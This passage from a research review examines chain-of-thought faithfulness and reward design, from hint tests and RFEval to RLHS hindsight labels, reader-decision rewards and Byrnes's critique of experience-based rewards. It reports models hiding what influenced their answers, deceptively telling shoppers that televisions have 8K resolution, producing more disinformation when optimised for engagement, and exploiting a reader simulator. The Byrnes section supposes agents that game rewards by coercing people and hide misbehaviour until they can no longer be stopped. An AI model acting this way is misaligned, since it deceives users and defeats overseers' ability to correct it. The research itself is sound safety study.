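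These rewards for method and style improved the reasoning where the pure outcome reward had not, so rewarding method doesn't have to make reasoning less faithful. GPT-4o's ratings depended on how the text looked, whereas causal importance is calculated from the policy's own probabilities, which readers can't see. Sufficiency is closer to an ordinary rating because a judge measures it from the text, and reasoning written after the fact can score well on it.

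### Flawed reasoning inserted by the researchers

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, tested whether models follow their reasoning by tampering with it. They wrote a flawed argument for each of 7,186 problems and placed it at the start of the model's chain of thought, as if the model had written it. They counted only cases where this argument opposed the model's usual conclusion. To pass, a model had to meet two conditions:

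- **Consistency.** With and without the inserted argument, the reasoning and answer had to support the same conclusion or explicitly justify any change.
- **Influence.** The inserted argument had to change the conclusion of either the reasoning or the answer.

Twelve open models failed in 49.7% of cases, mostly on the first condition. A typical failure was a silent correction, in which the model reached a different answer from the one the inserted argument supported but did not identify the argument's flaw. Models passed in 24% of programming cases and 28% of mathematics cases, compared with 70% of legal cases. Accuracy correlated only weakly with passing (0.09) once Han and colleagues adjusted for differences between models and tasks.

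They also compared versions of two models at different stages of training:

| Training after the base model | MiMo-7B, share passed | OLMo 3 7B, share passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| Imitating worked responses | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| RLVR only | 58.7% | Not tested |
| Imitation, then RLVR | 46.3% | 50.9% |

Adding RLVR after imitation lowered the pass rate by 10 to 14 percentage points, although RLVR alone hardly changed it in MiMo. The rows cover slightly different problems, because each version disagreed with the inserted argument in different cases. The definition may also explain part of the decline, because a model that openly rejects the flawed argument and returns to its usual conclusion meets the first condition but fails the second. Training that makes a model harder to mislead can therefore lower its score.

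Yu and colleagues got better results from imitation followed by RLVR, but their examples came from a model instructed to spell out every step, and they measured different properties. Together, the two studies suggest that the effect of an outcome reward depends heavily on how the model reasons before training with that reward starts.

### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the hint test. A chain of thought compresses a large calculation into a few sentences, so it has to leave things out. In their view, reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful.

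They first repeated the usual result, with small models failing the hint test in at least 80% of cases. Then they applied other tests to the failed cases. In one, they replaced the reasoning with three dots to see whether the answer changed. In another, they made the model unlearn individual steps. In some models, more than half of the cases that had failed the hint test passed one of these tests, which means the reasoning had mattered to the answer.

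Zaman and Srivastava also separated two routes by which a hint can influence an answer. If P is the probability of the hinted answer,

direct effect = P(with hint, original reasoning) − P(no hint, original reasoning)

indirect effect = P(no hint, hinted reasoning) − P(no hint, original reasoning).

Suppose the hinted answer starts at 10%, rises to 30% when the researchers add only the hint, and rises to 45% when they instead swap in only the reasoning the model wrote after seeing the hint. The direct effect of the hint is then 20 percentage points, and the indirect effect, through the reasoning, is 35. With the professor's opinion as the hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models, even when the reasoning never mentioned the professor. The reasoning therefore influenced the answer rather than only justifying it afterwards.

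This establishes that the text influenced the answer, but not that the text disclosed its own influences. The false claim about the Hohokam may well have led the model to its answer, but the professor's opinion had led the model to make that claim, and readers need to know this to decide whether to trust the answer.

Sampling gives mixed support to the idea of incompleteness. When Gemma 3 4B wrote 16 responses to the same question, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor was close to 90%. For the other two small models, the chance stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was black squares or an answer hidden in the prompt's metadata. Users also normally see only one response.

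### Hints that require no reasoning

A model can copy "the answer is D" without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write about the hint. Anthropic acknowledges that its questions weren't hard enough to require written reasoning, and that on harder tasks a model may have to reveal how it reached its answer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that a chain of thought may contain enough information for developers to monitor a model even if it leaves out some influences. METR compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad that a model uses when a task needs memory or planning.

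Dhoot's replication, which tested 11 models from six families, supports this view. The models often followed simple hints without saying so, but when using a hint required a calculation, they followed it at close to the baseline rate. Yu and colleagues similarly found that reasoning mattered most on tasks where it improved accuracy. Low scores on hint tests are therefore weak evidence about reasoning on problems that a model can't solve without writing out the steps. But many important influences on a model's answer, such as a user's opinion, require no calculation.

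Tests from 2026 show that the low rates found in 2025 don't apply to every model. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gave Anthropic's six kinds of hint to 12 open models, which acknowledged between 39.7% and 89.9% of the hints they followed. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. The models acknowledged hints least often when the hint was their own supposed earlier answer (35.5%) or the user's opinion (53.9%). A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final replies, so someone who read only the reply would usually miss them.

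These rates depend on how researchers classify responses. Young reports that three methods applied to the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The models also differ in much more than their rewards, so the comparison can't show which reward made some of them more faithful.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, used a test closer to the work of an AI assistant. They asked 15 open models for opinions, for instance on a county board's vote about resettling refugees, and gave them information about the user's political or ethical leanings. A response passed only if the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user, because a model can mention someone's views without revealing that it is adapting to them.

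All 15 models stated this decision less often when the information came from a tool, such as an email search, than when the same text was in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably reduce it.

The models also stated the decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes instead of reading a summary. If extra work always made models write down what influenced them, they should have stated it more often. But the inference may still have been too easy to need writing down, since each of the 11 models given a separate test identified the user's leaning more than 80% of the time.

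## Explanations trained three ways: preferred, correct, or useful to the reader

A faithful explanation of a model's answer may not help someone make a decision, and an unfaithful one may help a good deal. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one model under different rewards and measured how well people made decisions using each copy's explanations. The rewards differed in what they counted as the result of a text. A preference reward scored the explanation itself, a correctness reward scored the model's final answer, and a third reward scored what readers would probably decide after reading.

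### Hints about who wrote a post

People in the study read a short post and decided whether a person or an AI had written it. The researchers collected 2,260 Reddit posts from before the release of ChatGPT, then had GPT-5.4 summarise each one and write a new post from the summary. They therefore knew the right answer for every post. Below the post, readers saw two to six hints such as "Look for em dashes". The researchers left out any verdict because they worried that readers would simply adopt it.

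Hints from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 helped very little. The 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions and were right 51.3% of the time. They recognised 61.2% of the human posts but only 41.2% of the AI posts.

Shu and colleagues used these decisions to train a simulator, made up of five small neural networks, that predicts how readers will respond to a post with particular hints. On new posts its loss was 0.57, compared with 0.67 for a version that did not use the hints and 0.69 for a coin toss. When one of two sets of hints for the same post had led to clearly better decisions, the simulator picked that set 72.4% of the time.

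The reward for a set of hints was

reader-decision reward = log q,

where q is the simulator's probability that a reader will decide correctly. Raising q from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.69 to the reward, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only 0.18. The logarithm thus penalises hints that would mislead nearly everyone especially heavily. Training also subtracted 0.001 per token, so 100 extra tokens had to raise q from 0.60 to 0.66 to pay for themselves. Because of this penalty, two sets of hints that lead to exactly the same decisions can still earn different rewards, but the part of the reward that concerns style is small and explicit.

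### The trial

The researchers trained copies of Qwen 3.6 27B with GRPO, using this reward and three others:

- **Preference.** A reward model learned from 18,891 comparisons in which 1,819 people chose between two sets of hints.
- **Correctness.** The model wrote hints and then its own verdict on who had written the post. It earned 1 point for a correct verdict and lost 1 point for a wrong one, whatever the hints said.
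- **Imitated readers.** This reward copied the reader-decision reward, but the simulator learned from about 21,000 decisions by a language model that played the reader.

They then randomly assigned 1,277 people to one of seven conditions and collected 14,789 judgments on 678 new posts. The table shows readers' estimated accuracy in each condition, adjusted for differences between people and between posts.

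| Hints that readers saw | All posts | Human posts | AI posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader-decision reward | 63.8% | 66.7% | 60.8% |
| Imitated readers | 55.2% | 61.9% | 48.3% |
| Correctness reward | 54.7% | 61.1% | 48.2% |
| Preference reward | 54.0% | 62.9% | 44.9% |
| Untrained model, shown examples of good and bad hints | 53.1% | 63.3% | 42.6% |
| Untrained model | 51.2% | 59.9% | 42.4% |
| No hints | 50.2% | 55.0% | 45.4% |

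The reader-decision reward beat the best alternative by 8.6 percentage points, and their 95% confidence intervals (62.2% to 65.3% for the reader-decision reward, 53.5% to 56.8% for the alternative) do not overlap. The gap between the correctness and preference rewards is too small to rank them, especially as the preference condition had only 1,010 judgments.

After training on correctness, the model's own verdicts were right 85.6% of the time, but people who read its hints were right 54.7% of the time. The reward did not encourage the model to share with readers what it could detect.

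### Why people liked hints that didn't help

People did prefer the preference-trained hints to hints from an untrained commercial model, choosing them in 62.2% of 550 comparisons. Nobody compared the preference-trained hints with the reader-decision hints, which helped most, so we don't know which hints people would have preferred.

Shu and colleagues attribute the poor accuracy to which way the hints pointed. Some hints name features that readers associate with people, such as slang or typos, and others name features they associate with AI, such as neat balance. In the first round of data, readers recognised 65.3% of AI posts when the hints pointed towards AI, but only 37.3% when they pointed towards a human author. When GPT-5.4 classified the hints from each trained model, 81.4% of the reader-decision hints for AI posts pointed towards AI, compared with less than 40% in every other condition.

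One AI-written post, supposedly by a student who has to build a computer processor, includes the line "I'm not looking for someone to do the project for me". The reader-decision hints describe this line as a carefully balanced disclaimer, while the preference-trained hints cite it as a sign of the ethical awareness "common in genuine student queries". Both hints are specific and sound plausible, but the first suggests that an AI wrote the post and the second suggests that a student did.

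The preference labels could not have taught the model which way the hints should point. When one set of hints for an AI post pointed towards AI and the other towards a person, people preferred the set that pointed towards AI 50.8% of the time, as expected if they couldn't tell who had written the post. Length had a clearer effect, at least when the difference was large. Sets that were more than 50 words longer won 58.7% of comparisons. As with equally correct replies in the Arena votes, raters who couldn't see a difference in correctness chose based on other features.

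The correctness-trained model's hints also seem to have conflicted with its verdicts. Half of the posts came from AI, so to be right 85.6% of the time overall, the model must have correctly labelled at least 71% of the AI posts. Fewer than 40% of its hints for those posts pointed towards AI, so for about three in ten AI posts or more, it apparently described signs of a human author but still answered "AI". Rewarding the outcome had again allowed the stated reasons to diverge from the answer.

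### What the gain of nine points means

The reader-decision hints may work partly by giving readers the model's verdict indirectly. To earn the reward, the model has to work out who wrote the post and then choose cues that steer readers to that answer. If the labels were reversed, the same reward would train a model to steer readers to the wrong answer. A reader who copied the correctness-trained model's verdict every time would have been right far more often than 63.8%, but the trial had no such condition. Readers' accuracy also did not detectably rise as they worked through more posts, so the trial gives no sign that they were learning to spot AI writing for themselves.

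Training also exploited the simulator to some extent, producing some hints that raised the simulator's predictions more than they helped people. For the reader-decision hints, the simulator predicted that 71.2% of decisions would be correct, but people's unadjusted accuracy was 63.7%. The simulator did not overestimate accuracy for any of the other three trained models.

A second task produced a similar gain. People read speeches from the US Congress and decided whether a Democrat or a Republican had given each one. They were right 61.7% of the time with reader-decision hints, 51.2% with hints from the untrained model, which had seen examples, and 50.7% without hints. This trial, with 480 people and 4,787 judgments, had no preference or correctness condition, so only the AI-detection task compares all three rewards.

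That task has its own limits. The participants were unpaid volunteers who could stop whenever they liked. The conditions did not all run at the same time, so participants may have differed between conditions despite the random assignment. Every AI post came from GPT-5.4, so the useful hints may describe only that model's habits.

### Rating advice after the purchase

Shu and colleagues replaced preference labels with decisions, but Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, kept the labels and changed when the judge gave them. In their main setting, a customer with a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, asks a chatbot about three products. The chatbot can see all the products' features, but the customer can't. The customer then buys one product or none.

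During training, the language model Llama 3.1 70B played the customer and supplied the labels. In the ordinary version, it compared two conversations as soon as they ended. In the hindsight version, it first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the product the customer bought met the requirement.

The researchers scored the real benefit to the customer separately:

- utility = 0 if the customer buys nothing
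- utility = −1 if the product doesn't meet the requirement
- utility = price of the cheapest suitable product / price paid, otherwise.

A customer who pays $1,800 when a suitable television costs $1,500 therefore scores 0.83. When the researchers trained Llama 2 7B with PPO on immediate labels, its average satisfaction rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but utility fell to −0.71. Training on hindsight labels produced a lower rating, 0.41, but a higher utility, 0.18.

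Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with two versions of Llama 3 8B, trained with DPO on the two kinds of label.

| | Trained on immediate labels | Trained on hindsight labels |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on whether buyers would return the product | 64% | 23% |

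Straight after the conversation, people rated the chatbot trained on immediate labels almost the same as the one trained on hindsight labels, although the first led many customers to buy the wrong product. In one example, the first chatbot falsely says that two televisions have 8K resolution, while the second says that none of the televisions do. People's immediate ratings of the first chatbot had no significant correlation with utility.

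The simulated outcome helps because the chatbot can't talk its way to a better one. In simplified form,

immediate value = average utility, given what the customer believes after the conversation

hindsight value = average utility, given what the simulator predicts.

A false claim about resolution raises the immediate value, but it doesn't raise the hindsight value as long as the simulator predicts how well the product will suit the customer without reading the conversation. The simulator can make mistakes, but the chatbot can't cause them. Even when the small chatbot model served as its own simulator, utility after PPO training was 0.12, not far below the 0.18 achieved with a larger model as the simulator.

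The hindsight reward comes from a judge's choice between two conversations, so it is still a preference reward. But it favours results, because the judge knows what they were. In effect, Liang and colleagues built the informed-user test into training by asking which conversation the customer would prefer once the facts were known. Their evidence is narrower than the table may suggest, because people took part only in the evaluation, worked from requirements the researchers assigned and chose from a few prepared questions.

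### Prejudgement and measured consequences

Silver and Sutton would go further and base the reward on what happens in the world. In one of their examples, an expert who approves a cake recipe is prejudging the cake, because the expert has only predicted how it will taste. Someone who eats the cake and says it is tasty is reporting a consequence.

The difference hardly matters for a poem, because a reader who rates it has already had the benefit of reading it. It matters for advice, where the benefit comes later, and for the hints about AI posts, where the benefit depends on what the reader decides.

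To replace prejudgement, Silver and Sutton list dozens of quantities that a system could measure, including profit, sales and likes. No single one would suit every user, so they propose a reward that a neural network assembles from such signals according to the user's goal. In its simplest form, this could be

reward = w₁ × signal 1 + w₂ × signal 2 + …

For the goal "improve my fitness", the signals might be heart rate, sleep and steps. The system would adjust the weights whenever users said they were dissatisfied, so a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of learning from measurements. Silver and Sutton think this would let people gradually correct a bad reward before it did great harm, though they say there is no guarantee that the system would pursue perfectly what people want. They also acknowledge that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act on their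 own for long periods.

### Byrnes's reply

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) accepts that future AI will probably learn mainly from experience, but argues that measured rewards don't make such a system safe.

He first describes how an agent could game each signal. If the reward counts steps on a fitness tracker, an agent can attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If it depends on a Spanish exam in five years, an agent can bribe or threaten the examiner. If it depends on signs of human happiness, an agent can force or alter people to produce those signs.

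He also argues that adjustable weights don't help. If every combination of signals rewards dangerous behaviour when an agent pursues it hard enough, a system that chooses among them can only pick a bad one. He compares the range of possible rewards to a "100-dimensional snake pit".

Finally, he explains why the problem might stay hidden. Today, when developers notice an agent gaming its reward, they switch it off and change the reward. A sufficiently capable agent would anticipate this and behave well until the developers could no longer stop it.

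Byrnes limits this argument to future agents whose behaviour comes almost entirely from reinforcement learning. He thinks the kindness of today's chatbots is mostly genuine, because they learned it by imitating human text. He also expects that a safe reward exists, although nobody has a plan for building one. Shortening the agent's horizon, for example by rewarding fitness over the next hour, would reduce the danger but also remove the ability to plan ahead that makes learning from experience attractive.

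### How the two arguments fare in the experiments

Both experiments support the complaint about prejudgement. People preferred hints that barely helped them, and they gave almost the same immediate rating to a chatbot that misled them and one that didn't. The hint results also fit the prediction that raters will overlook a good strategy, since people were almost indifferent to the direction of the cues even though their accuracy depended largely on it.

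However, both experiments trained models on predicted consequences rather than real ones. Liang and colleagues still improved real shoppers' results using labels that came entirely from a language model, but Shu and colleagues lost most of the benefit when they replaced readers with one. This is probably because a shopping simulator can look up whether a television has 8K resolution, whereas the reader simulator had to predict how people would react to a hint. The language model that played the reader judged 76.4% of posts correctly, compared with 51.3% for real readers, so it was a poor guide to which hints people needed.

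The evidence on Byrnes's argument is much weaker. The overoptimistic reader simulator is a small instance of the gaming he describes, and the researchers discovered it by checking against real decisions, as he says developers can for now. But these models could only write text, so they couldn't tamper with a measurement or hide from a developer. The experiments therefore can't confirm or refute his prediction about more capable agents.

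Liang and colleagues' method answers part of the objection by keeping the conversation away from the simulator that predicts the outcome. An agent that acts in the world is harder to isolate. A fitness assistant, for example, has to influence the user's step count to be useful, and whatever lets it do that honestly may also let it cheat.

### Consequences for whom, and when

A measured consequence can also be the wrong one to train for. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to win sales, votes and social media engagement from simulated audiences. Sales and likes are on Silver and Sutton's list. The models generally got better at winning these, and in a test, real people preferred a trained model's product description to the original model's in 56.2% of 925 choices.

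Rates of misleading content also rose, in 18 of 20 comparisons with the untrained models. GPT-4o measured these rates by checking the texts for five kinds of harmful content, such as false claims about a product. Most of the rates were low, so even large relative increases were often small in absolute terms. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts had the largest relative increase, 188.6%, rising from 1.66% to 4.79%. In Llama's posts, disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53% under the same training.

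El and Zou's customers chose between two descriptions and never received the product. A sale was therefore a real outcome for the seller, but the buyer had only judged the product in advance. Similarly, customers rated Liang and colleagues' chatbot before learning what they had bought. For the reward to depend on the buyer's result, the researchers would have had to measure that result after delivery.

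Even then, someone has to decide how long to wait. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on the error from stopping early. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before and the rewards at any step differ by at most R, then the consequences after the first N steps can change a comparison between two policies by no more than

γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, this is 3.1 points out of a possible total of 10 after 10 steps, but less than 0.05 after 50. A judge who sees only the first few consequences of a piece of advice can therefore prefer the worse advice.

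Outcomes take time to observe. Silver and Sutton note that trials of a new drug can't be completed overnight, and Shu and colleagues spent four months collecting reader decisions for a single yes-or-no question. Liang and colleagues chose simulation partly because exposing people to real consequences raises practical and ethical problems.

In that study, the reader-decision reward needed only slightly more human judgments than the preference reward, but it also needed a known answer for every post. The researchers had these answers because they had commissioned the AI posts and the human posts predated ChatGPT. For a question such as whether to leave a job, nobody has the answer during training, and the user who asked may never learn how the other choice would have turned out.
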